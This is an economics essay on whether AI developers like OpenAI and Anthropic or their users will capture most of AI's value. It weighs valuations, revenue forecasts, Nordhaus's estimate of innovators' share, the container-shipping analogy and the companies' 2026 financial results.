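When Peterson's paper appeared in October 2026, investors were already discussing higher valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. To justify these valuations, the two companies would together need $5.37 trillion of revenue in the main case, which is more than the entire $5 trillion pool, and $1.41 trillion in the optimistic case.

Both prices have since come down. In September, investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI then sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early November, it had reportedly raised the first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. By 2 December,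 it had cut its target to $20 billion, still at $1.25 trillion. Kitson writes that, according to some analysts, it may have to accept a lower valuation unless market conditions improve significantly.

Anthropic's price moved faster because the company went public. On 10 November it set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). On 19 November its shares went on sale at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company was worth $2.01 trillion at the open and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News (2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The next day the shares closed at $88.91, which made the company worth $1.6 trillion.

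At valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.6 trillion for Anthropic, Peterson's formula gives a combined requirement of about $4.4 trillion in the main case, or 89% of a $5 trillion pool, and about $1.2 trillion in the optimistic case, or 23%.

Even a listed company's value depends on how its shares are counted. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a value at the first-day close about $450 billion lower than the one ABC News reported. Much of the difference arises because the lower value leaves out shares that could be issued later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports from the company's filing that about 13.1 billion shares would exist after the sale, and that options and stock awards could add another 2.8 billion. In Peterson's main case, using the higher value instead of the lower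 one raises Anthropic's required revenue from about $2.0 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

### Why a price is not a forecast

The price investors pay for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic is consistent with many revenue forecasts, so it doesn't show that they expect these firms to earn trillions of dollars. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation fits revenue of $1.32 trillion if investors want a 15% return and expect a 25% margin, but it also fits revenue of $347 billion if they want a 10% return and expect a 40% margin. Peterson treats the prices as hypothetical targets and says that he cannot establish what investors actually expected.

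Changes in the price are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day, in a week when the Nasdaq index fell 10%. Some investors may have lowered their forecasts for Anthropic, while others may have wanted a higher return for holding any technology share, which lowers the price even if their revenue forecast stays the same. An analyst who keeps the discount rate at 15% will attribute the whole fall to a lower revenue forecast.

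A price is also closer to the average of a company's possible future values than to the most likely one. If investors gave a company a 10% chance of being worth $9 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, and didn't mind the risk, they would pay about $900 billion for it. A reverse valuation would then produce the revenue of a $900 billion company, an outcome that none of them expects.

Peterson's calculation requires $2.79 trillion in revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and the total would be about the same if only one of them could dominate the market. Suppose each has an equal chance of winning and the loser will be worth nothing. Each company's price is the average of those two outcomes, or half of what the winner will be worth. The winner will therefore be worth as much as the two prices combined, and would need about $2.79 trillion in revenue by itself.

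The price can also overstate what the business itself is worth. Investors in private companies often buy preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares gives too high a value. Investors that are also suppliers could accept a lower return on their shares because they profit from selling to the company. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, and several of them sell the chips or computing that Anthropic needs to grow. Peterson allows for such effects by lowering λ to 0.75, which reduces the required revenue by about a quarter, but the right value of λ is unknown.

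Finally, the formula gives the revenue a company needs but not the probability that the company will earn it. Most of the value lies after year ten, so the calculation assumes that an AI developer can stay profitable for decades, which is the assumption forecasters dispute most.

### Building up from computing capacity

AI developers can only sell as much AI as their computers can run, and they have to plan data centres years in advance. A forecaster can therefore estimate revenue by multiplying the planned capacity that companies have announced by revenue per unit of capacity. Capacity is usually measured as the electrical power that the equipment can draw, in gigawatts (GW).

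Peterson estimates OpenAI's future revenue from its projected computing capacity. The company reported revenue of more than $20 billion and about 1.9 GW of computing in 2025, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, projected in October 2026 that eight sites of OpenAI's Stargate programme would have 7.95 GW by the end of 2028. Peterson keeps OpenAI's other capacity at its 2025 level and subtracts 0.21 GW to avoid counting it twice, which gives 9.64 GW. At the 2025 revenue per gigawatt, that capacity would bring in roughly $100 billion a year by the end of 2028, which would require revenue to grow by about 72% a year.

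The estimate assumes that builders finish the sites on time, enough customers pay for the extra capacity, and revenue per gigawatt stays the same. The last assumption is probably the weakest. Newer chips and more efficient models produce more text from the same electricity, which raises revenue per gigawatt, while falling prices lower it. Peterson cites figures from the cloud platform Vercel which suggest that OpenAI's traffic there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of that traffic at published prices rose by only about 15%.

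OpenAI itself forecasts $105 billion of revenue in 2027, at least a year before the capacity calculation reaches that level. Both can be right only if OpenAI earns more per gigawatt than it did in 2025 or uses capacity that the calculation leaves out.

PIMCO, a large investment manager, used a similar method in 2025 but started from spending on servers. At $350,000 per server, $200 billion buys about 570,000 servers. PIMCO assumed that each one produces 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and is busy half the time. It also assumed typical consumer usage, which works out at about 10,000 tokens a day per person, and concluded that the servers could support 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 a month each, those users would pay about $1.2 trillion a year. Slightly different assumptions about speed and usage gave anywhere from 2 billion to 8 billion users.

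PIMCO argued that companies were building as if this revenue would arrive, but did not predict that it would. If AI paid for itself only by saving labour, $1.2 trillion a year would lower workers' share of US national income by about four percentage points, similar to the fall between 2000 and 2010. PIMCO concluded that investors were also counting on AI to produce new ideas and products.

The $20 is far more than the average user pays now. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use its products each week and that nearly 100 million of them subscribe. Its forecast revenue of $35 billion for 2026, including sales to businesses, comes to about $2.40 a month per weekly user. At that rate, PIMCO's servers would bring in around $140 billion a year.

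Capacity estimates work best over two or three years, while customers want more computing than developers can supply. Once there is enough for everyone, capacity sets only an upper limit on sales. The estimates are also less independent of companies' hopes than they seem, because developers order data centres based on their own revenue forecasts. Their main limitation is that they predict revenue, not profit. Two developers with the same capacity could earn the same revenue, but one might pay most of it to its cloud supplier.

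### Applying a historical rate of capture

In the last method, a forecaster multiplies an estimate of the value AI will create by the fraction of value that innovators have kept from earlier technologies, usually Nordhaus's 3%. Of the four methods, only this one starts from the value created, so it connects directly to the growth forecasts.

| Forecast | Extra US output a year, after ten years | 3% of it |
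|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | $0.3–0.45 trillion | $9–14 billion |
| Median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues | $1.5 trillion | $45 billion |
| Amodei, growth of 10% or more | over $33 trillion | over $1 trillion |

These amounts are for all AI innovators together. They are rough because extra output is not the same as value created and because the forecasts cover only the United States. The highest amount is again about a hundred times the lowest, this time because forecasters disagree so much about growth.

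The historical rate can also be used to check company prices. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI and Anthropic together generate about $700 billion of free cash flow in year ten. If that were 3% of the value AI creates, AI would create about $23 trillion of value a year, more than three quarters of current US output. In the optimistic case, the cash flow is about $290 billion and the value nearly $10 trillion. These values are too high because part of the cash flow is a normal return to investors, but they would remain large after any reasonable correction. Anyone who thinks the prices are right therefore has to expect either growth near the top of the published forecasts or a capture rate well above 3%.

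A capture rate well above 3% is possible, because Nordhaus's figure is an average and a few firms may have kept much more than the rest. Applying the figure to AI also requires deciding which firms count as innovators. If they include the firms that design AI chips, the 3% has to cover Nvidia's profits as well as OpenAI's, and the method gives no way to divide it between them. The rate can vary too, since in Nordhaus's model it depends on how much of the benefit an innovator can keep at first and how quickly imitators compete away the extra profit.

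## The view that users and consumers will keep most of the value

People who expect users to keep most of AI's value usually argue from history. Rivals copy a successful invention and compete on price, so most of the gain reaches buyers within a few years. If AI follows this pattern, the companies that build it could transform the economy and still earn little more than a normal return.

The main evidence comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which estimates that American producers kept 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the economic profits that firms earn from innovation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Nordhaus's estimate as about 3%, near the top of his range.

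### How an innovator's profit appears and fades

Nordhaus's model begins with a competitive industry in which every firm uses the same technology, so the price equals the cost of production. Then one firm finds a cheaper method. It can't charge more than the old cost, because customers would go to its rivals, and it may have to charge much less if rivals can partly copy the method. The model describes the innovator's position with a single number, appropriability, written here as a:

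```
price = new cost + a × (old cost − new cost)
```

Suppose the cost falls from $100 to $90 and appropriability is 7%. The price becomes $90.70, so the innovator earns 70 cents on each sale and the customer saves $9.30.

The innovator's 70 cents then shrinks as patents expire, rivals find their own ways to cut costs and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes a constant decay rate, d. If d is 20% a year, the 70 cents falls to 26 cents after five years and 9 cents after ten. The $10 saving lasts, so customers end up with nearly all of it.

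An industry that keeps innovating earns new profits while its old ones fade. If its productivity grows at a steady rate h, its economic profit settles at a fixed fraction of its costs:

```
profit margin = a × h / (d − h)
```

With appropriability of 7%, a decay rate of 20% and productivity growth of 1.3% a year, roughly the average that Nordhaus's results imply, the margin is about 0.5%. With productivity growth of 15% a year, it rises to 21%. An industry that innovates very quickly can therefore be highly profitable while its customers keep nearly all the value of each innovation. So high profits at AI companies would not by themselves refute the view that users gain most.

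The formula works only if profits decay faster than productivity grows. Prices of AI models have been falling by much more than 20% a year, so anyone applying it to AI developers would have to assume a much higher decay rate.

### From profit margins to 2.2%

Nordhaus used official data on American businesses outside farming to compare productivity growth with the profit margin, measured as all income from capital divided by total costs. In years when productivity grew one percentage point faster, margins were about 0.4 points higher. With ten-year averages, the difference was about 0.5 points.

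This relationship gives only the approximate ratio of appropriability to the decay rate, so Nordhaus set the decay rate at 20% a year, based on how long companies keep paying to renew their patents. Eight versions of the calculation produced appropriability estimates between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central value.

He then compared the present value of innovators' profits with the present value of the whole benefit. A simplified version of that calculation is:

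```
share = a × (r − g) / (r − g + d)
```

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. The benefit of an innovation grows with the economy and lasts indefinitely, but the innovator's share of it shrinks at the rate d. Nordhaus used a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, which gives 7% × 7% / 27%, or about 1.8%. His own result was 2.2%, and his estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%. Rounding may explain the gap, because his eight estimates of appropriability average 8.3%, and the simple formula gives 2.2% with that figure.

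The table shows the innovator's share under other assumptions, with the same discount and growth rates.

| Appropriability | Decay of 5% a year | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 13.0% | 6.1% |

Even an innovator that keeps half of the benefit at first and loses its advantage slowly ends up with less than a third of the total. Faster growth in the benefit lowers the innovator's share further, because more of the benefit arrives after its advantage has faded. If the benefit grew by 8% a year instead of 3%, Nordhaus's central values would give a share of 0.6%.

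An AI industry with appropriability of 30% and a decay rate of 10% would keep about 12% of the value it creates, more than five times Nordhaus's estimate. Even that share would not easily justify AI developers' current valuations. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI and Anthropic generate $700 billion of cash in year ten. If the industry kept 12%, AI would have to create about $5.8 trillion of value a year to produce that cash, nearly four times the extra US output that the median economist's forecast implies.

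### The dot-com boom

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the technology stocks of the late 1990s. He supposed that computers, software and communications made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and that their productivity suddenly began to grow by 15% a year. The new technology would then add about $75 billion of benefit in the first year and about another $75 billion each year after that.

If the companies could keep 90% of this, their market value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. (The 90% comes from the main text. A footnote to the same calculation gives one half, with the same $5.8 trillion.) If they kept 7%, the increase would be $410 billion. An investor could have been right about the technology and still have paid about fourteen times too much for the increase in the companies' value.

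Nordhaus gave two other reasons to expect low profits. New firms could enter the industry easily, and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. His example was the encyclopedia. Competing with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once took many scholars and a large publishing operation, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free.

The copying argument applies less well to AI. An online encyclopedia costs almost nothing to serve to another reader, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power that someone has to pay for. Companies can also sell access to a model without letting customers copy it.

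*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), a revised version of the paper, extended the estimates to major industries and reached the same conclusion. Nordhaus blamed the bubble on what he called the alchemist fallacy, presumably after an alchemist who learns to make gold and expects to sell it at the old price.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate is less sensitive than it seems to the assumed decay rate, which looks like its weakest part. The data fix the ratio of appropriability to the decay rate, so a lower decay rate implies lower appropriability. In the first of Nordhaus's eight versions, a decay rate of 10% gives appropriability of 3.9%, and the simple formula puts the innovator's share at 1.6%. A decay rate of 40% gives appropriability of 15.7% and a share of 2.3%. Appropriability of 30% with a decay rate of 10% can't describe the average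 industry in his data, because margins would have to respond nearly eight times as strongly to productivity as they did.

A more serious weakness is that margins and productivity both tend to rise in booms, whether or not innovation caused the profits, which would make Nordhaus's estimate too high. He tried to estimate how profits fade from year to year but gave up after getting impossible results, which he attributed to the business cycle. Another problem pushes the estimate down, because his method counts profits as coming from innovation only if they rise and fall with productivity growth. A company that earned the same high margin every year from an old invention would add nothing to the estimate, although investors in AI developers are hoping for this kind of profit.

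Nordhaus's data also cover the profits of all American businesses outside farming, not just those of inventors. They include, for example, any gain from new computers that a retailer kept as profit. So if AI is like the average technology of the period, the firms that supply AI and the firms that use it would share the 2.2%. International trade adds some error, because American firms profit abroad from their inventions and use foreign inventions at home. Nordhaus couldn't tell which way this biased the result.

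The 2.2% also leaves out normal returns, which many people who predict large profits for AI companies probably count. Studies of research spending include them, which is partly why they produce much higher shares. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) used data on 1,985 American firms up to 2015 to estimate that an extra dollar of research earned a return of 13.6% for the firm and 57.7% for society, so the firm received a little under a quarter of the total. The gap between the two returns had widened since an earlier study using the same method.

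Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, finds that the social return to research is 6.24 times the private return, so the firm keeps 16% of the social return. The older accounting method gives a ratio of 2.62 for the same firms, or a 38% share, mainly because it credits an innovator with the output that its rivals lose. These studies measure the return on one more dollar of research, so they are weak evidence about a firm's total profit. Much of the benefit that the firm doesn't keep goes to other companies that learn from its research, so a low share for the innovator doesn't mean that consumers get the rest.

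### Profits since 2001

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and some measures of profit have risen a great deal since the 1980s. Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) measures "pure profit", which is what remains after paying workers and the normal cost of capital. Its share of the value that companies add rose by 13.5 percentage points from the early 1980s to 2014.

The starting year matters. Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, found that the profit share fell from 1946 to the early 1980s and then rose, but in 2015 was still lower than in the years after the Second World War. Nordhaus's data therefore include the whole fall and about half of the rise.

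Other researchers doubt that the rise was so large. In *Profit Puzzles and the Fall of Public-Firm Profit Rates*, Davis, Sollaci and Traina (2023) used a similar method and found that the economic profit share rose from −6% in 1980 to 4% in 2019. They think the long periods of apparent losses are a sign of mismeasurement. Economists usually take the cost of capital from financial markets, which reflect listed companies, and apply it to all companies. Davis and colleagues found that listed companies' own return on capital had fallen by about a third since 1980 and that their economic profits were low and stable. By their calculation, the profit rate of private companies nearly doubled. If they are right, the big listed technology companies as a group have not earned unusually large profits on their capital, although a few of them may have.

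Even if Barkai's larger figure is correct, the conclusion depends on how much of the rise came from innovation. Nordhaus's central estimates put innovators' profits at about 0.5% of output. If a tenth of Barkai's increase came from innovation, and the decay rate and productivity growth stayed the same, innovators' profits would be nearly four times as large, and their share of the benefit would rise from 2.2% to about 8%. If half did, their share would be about a third. None of these studies shows which fraction is right, and profits can also rise because firms face fewer competitors or pay lower wages. Barkai found that labour's share fell more in industries that had become more concentrated.

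Profits have also risen since 2015. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that after-tax profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average* (Tully, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure and warns investors against expecting more. These are ordinary profits, which include the normal return on capital.

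Baker's figures for separate industries are more relevant to Nordhaus's argument. Nordhaus pointed out that the computers and electronics, electrical equipment and information industries together lost $8 billion in 2000. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in information, while the economy grew by 53.5% in dollar terms. These are the industries where he most doubted that innovators could keep their profits. But profits rose even more in fossil fuels, by 590%, so innovation can't be the whole explanation.

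The average may also be a poor guide to AI because industries differ so much. Nordhaus contrasted drug companies, which keep much of the value of a new medicine while its patent lasts, with farming, where productivity grew very fast without making farmers or the makers of their equipment especially profitable. AI looks more like the drug business in that a few companies sell the best models, but AI developers can't rely on a patent to keep rivals out for years. How quickly rivals catch up matters more than how much a developer can charge at first. If a developer initially keeps 30% of the benefit of a new model and loses half of its remaining advantage every six months, the simple formula gives it a share of 1.4%, less than the share Nordhaus found for the average innovator.

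### Container shipping

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay in the investing publication Colossus. He compared AI to container shipping, relying heavily on Marc Levinson's book *The Box* for the history.

In 1956, the company that became SeaLand launched the first container ship, the *Ideal-X*. Its founder, Malcom McLean, had realised that customers wanted their goods moved and didn't care how. A container could go from truck to ship to train without anyone unpacking it, which cut loading costs and the time ships spent idle in port. McLean avoided established competitors at first. He refitted cheap ships left over from the Second World War, worked coastal routes that were losing business to new highways, and based the company in Newark instead of Manhattan.

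Two investors did well by selling in 1969. McLean sold SeaLand to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds that January, and the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig, who had invested $8.5 million in 1965 at $8.50 a share, sold at $50. R.J. Reynolds and the other companies that bought into container shipping in the late 1960s were disappointed. McLean bought another shipping line in 1978, and it was bankrupt by 1986.

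Every large shipping line could see the advantages of containers, and they all entered the business around 1965, when containers began to look practical. The US Maritime Administration had started work on standard containers in 1958, and McLean never had time to lock in customers with his own design or sign exclusive deals with ports. Containers still carried less than 1% of trade in 1968, but shipping lines spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972. For years they had more capacity than cargo. They cut their rates, their profits shrank, and many of them merged or formed cartels.

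Most of the gains went to companies that shipped goods and to their customers. Sea freight became much cheaper from about 1980. IKEA grew from a provincial Scandinavian furniture company in 1972 to the world's largest furniture retailer by 2008. Walmart used the more predictable deliveries to hold less stock. Other companies, including Sears and Woolworth, had the same cheap shipping but declined because they didn't change how they did business. Shipbuilders also profited, but only until orders collapsed after about 1973.

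Neumann contrasts this with the personal computer, which IBM, HP and DEC ignored for years because their customers weren't asking for it. *The New York Times* mentioned personal computers only four times in 1976. By the time IBM launched its own in 1981, Apple had raised $100 million in its public offering. Neumann concludes that innovators need a period in which large companies underestimate them, and that AI developers never had one. He expects users of AI to gain the most, as knowledge-intensive services such as medical care, education and advice become cheaper.

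Neumann's argument explains why some innovators get rich and others don't, which Nordhaus's averages can't. But it rests mainly on two cases, and he knew how both had turned out when he chose them. The shipping container is also an imperfect comparison for AI, because any competitor can build a steel box, while a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing to train, and its developer can keep the details secret.

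Neumann also thought in 2025 that generative AI was already improving only gradually, which was wrong. He advised people who didn't already own shares in AI developers to stay away and expected the largest technology companies to end up owning the survivors. Since then, Anthropic has gone public as a separate company, at a much higher valuation than it had in the spring. This doesn't refute him, because his prediction concerns what happens after competitors have built enough capacity. SeaLand's shares similarly rose nearly sixfold in the four years before the rate war.

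### What users of AI chatbots get today

Current surveys fit the view that users are getting most of the value. According to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), which quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson, Americans received about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from it in the United States.

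The surplus has since grown to $183 billion a year, but revenue has grown much faster. The personal blog post *what ai is actually worth*, by stevenc81, puts American AI revenue at $80–100 billion a year in 2026. The ratio of surplus to revenue has therefore fallen to about 2 to 1, from about 8 to 1 in 2024 on the post's figures. The post takes this as a sign that producers are rapidly capturing more of the value. However, the surplus covers only what individual adults say AI is worth to them, while much of the revenue comes from businesses, whose gains are missing from the comparison. The comparison also uses producers' revenue, not their profit.

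How people use chatbots is better evidence that competition could keep prices low. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average respondent used 2.6 different AI products, and only a quarter had access to a paid subscription. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued having AI similarly. People who used several products didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, after controlling for differences such as how often they used it. The researchers suggest that the typical user may see the products as close substitutes. If so, a developer that raised its price would lose many customers to its rivals.

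Business customers may find it harder to switch, because they build a model into their own products and procedures. For users and consumers to keep most of the value, competition would also have to last. Neumann himself expects AI developers and application companies to merge into a few large firms, as the shipping lines did. The shipping lines' customers, such as IKEA, still kept most of the gains, but the shipping lines didn't compete with them. Neumann thinks that AI developers will take the earnings of any application company that becomes valuable, by charging it more or by offering the same product themselves.

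## The view that leading AI platforms will capture a large share

Most innovators lose their profits because rivals copy their work. People who expect the leading platforms to keep a large share of AI's value think copying the best models will get harder. They expect these models to cost more to build than most firms can raise, and they expect the leaders to use AI to improve their models faster than others can follow. In Nordhaus's terms, AI developers would have high appropriability and a low decay rate.

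### Why a few developers might stay ahead

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) that such economies of scale could leave the industry with only a few firms, although competition among the leading developers has been fierce so far.

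Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the size of these fixed costs. According to Peterson, its gross margin was reportedly above 80% in September, before subtracting cloud companies' fees and the cost of training. Serving customers therefore took less than 20% of revenue, while computing of all kinds took 58% in the third quarter. If the two figures are comparable, Anthropic spent more than $6 billion that quarter on computing for training and research.

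Suppose two developers each spend $25 billion a year on research and training, and pay 20 cents to serve each dollar of sales. One has sales of $80 billion and makes $39 billion. The other has sales of $20 billion and loses $9 billion. If the larger one cuts its prices by a quarter and the smaller one has to match the cut, then at the same sales volumes the larger one still makes $19 billion, while the smaller one loses $14 billion.

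Fixed costs keep rivals out only if they are large compared with the market. Each of these developers needs about $31 billion of sales to break even, so a $100 billion market has room for three. A $500 billion market has room for sixteen, unless the cost of keeping up rises too. That cost may well rise, since OpenAI's private projections include $856 billion of spending on computing, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But if every developer has to spend its gross profit on the next model, the industry could have very few firms and still earn no economic profit.

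Having many users may also strengthen the leading developers, because they see more of the cases in which their models fail, can fix them, and may then attract more users. The OECD lists these feedback loops, reputation, and the difficulty of switching suppliers among the reasons early leaders could keep their position. It treats them as risks for regulators to watch, and they may turn out to be small.

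The most ambitious version of the argument is that AI will speed up AI research. OpenAI has made building an automated AI researcher one of its business goals, and Anthropic reports that its models write a substantial part of their own code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI.

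Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, while the rival makes half as much and reaches the same turning point. The rival is still six months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress. Customers would see a bigger difference between the two models, and the leader could charge more for its own. The rival could still catch up if the leader's methods leaked or if research ran into limits that more AI couldn't overcome.

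### Selling work instead of software

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, such as fixing a fault in a program. Developers hope that employers will compare an agent's price with a worker's pay, which is far higher than the price of software. OpenAI's benchmark price for a business subscription is $240 a year for each employee. If an agent took over a tenth of the work of an employee who costs $80,000 a year, it would save the employer $8,000 a year. A developer that charged half of that would receive $4,000, about 17 times the subscription price.

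Workers receive roughly half of US output, or about $15 trillion a year. If AI agents took over a tenth of that work and their developers kept half of the savings, the developers would receive $750 billion a year from the United States alone. In Peterson's optimistic case, OpenAI and Anthropic together need $733 billion of revenue in year ten to justify their spring valuations.

An employer would pay the $4,000 only if nobody else offered a similar agent for less. If several agents were equally good, the price would fall towards the cost of computing, however much the employee earned. So the argument that agents will let leading platforms capture a large share depends on a few developers staying ahead.

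Agents could raise developers' revenue even while prices fall, because they use far more computing per task than a chatbot does. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise for this reason, especially for large users. According to Peterson, companies that were already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 received about four times as much text from it by March 2026. Anthropic made about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue from customers who paid by usage.

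### Revenue and losses so far

Anthropic is close to covering its costs, while OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns. The table gives their results for the second and third quarters of 2026, taken from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges, and OpenAI may adjust its figures differently.

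| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 18% | almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating profit | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about $2.2 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its operating loss, before any adjustments, was about $1.3 billion, compared with more than $8 billion in all of 2025. Most of its $104 billion net loss was a non-cash charge on its convertible notes. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it had built the business with little of its investors' money. This is the best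 financial evidence for the platform view, although Anthropic also paid its staff partly in shares, which dilutes its other shareholders.

The quarterly results give less clear evidence of economies of scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had revenue of about $4.7 billion and an adjusted margin of −13% in the first quarter. In the second quarter, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and adjusted costs rose by about $4 billion, or 59 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, costs rose by about 94 cents for each extra dollar. Anthropic blames expensive computing bought at short notice, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. Lower prices and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Until the cheaper capacity arrives, growth adds much less to Anthropic's profit than its large fixed costs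 would suggest.

OpenAI's revenue has stopped rising for now. The company told investors that its annual run rate in September was about $50 billion, below the $70 billion it had indicated earlier (*OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, The Irish Times, 2026). The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections (*OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, EconoTimes, 2026). Three months at that rate would bring in $12.5 billion, so OpenAI could report 25% growth for the fourth quarter even though its sales have been flat since September.

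Both companies expect their revenue to grow substantially. OpenAI has privately projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, seven times its current run rate. Anthropic reportedly forecasts $190–200 billion in 2028, nearly three times its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI remains large even after subtracting the cloud companies' fees, which Anthropic counts as revenue. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16% on those sales, or 7.6% of total revenue. Subtracting 7.6% from its third-quarter revenue would leave about $15.7 billion, more than one and a half times OpenAI's.

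### Income beyond selling access

Subscriptions and usage fees may not bring in enough to justify the companies' valuations, so investors could be counting on other income. Advertising is the most advanced of these other sources. In March, OpenAI reported that a trial of ads in ChatGPT had reached an annualized run rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $3 billion by early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $3 billion figure follows a spike on Cyber Monday, so $2 billion is probably a better guide to a full year. Even $3 billion is only 6% of OpenAI's total run rate. Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

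Both companies have also invested in businesses that install AI for customers and redesign the customers' work around it. OpenAI owns a majority of the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it launched in May. Peterson cites reports that OpenAI's partners in the venture will receive a return of at least 17.5%, with a cap on profits, and that OpenAI guaranteed them a way to sell after five years. On those terms, OpenAI bears much of the risk if the business does badly. Anthropic reportedly holds a minority stake in a similar company, set up with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and committed about $300 million to it.

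Consulting is a large business, but it is small compared with these valuations. Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI needs $330 billion in year ten, about 30 times as much.

Developers can also own part of the companies that use their models. OpenAI has a stake of undisclosed size in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT services businesses. If AI makes these firms more profitable, OpenAI gains as an owner as well as a supplier. It has also announced an equally owned venture with SoftBank to sell AI to Japanese companies. SoftBank's telecoms company will include the venture's sales in its own accounts, so OpenAI would benefit through its share of the profit, not the revenue.

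Licences and royalties could bring AI companies more income if AI starts making valuable discoveries. In January, Friar proposed licensing agreements and payments tied to results in scientific work. So far the companies have disclosed little income of this kind. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran experiments proposed by GPT-5 in its automated laboratory and cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither it nor OpenAI has said whether OpenAI receives a royalty.

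Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, which could let it develop discoveries itself. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off from Google DeepMind, already has its own drug candidates. Owning a drug brings in more money than licensing a model to the drug's owner, but the owner also pays for the trials, including those of drugs that fail.

If a drug had $10 billion in annual sales and OpenAI received a 5% royalty, it would earn $500 million a year. OpenAI would need 660 such drugs to earn $330 billion a year. Royalties can therefore justify a large part of the valuation only if AI produces valuable discoveries on a scale that no drug company has approached.

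### Firms that span several layers

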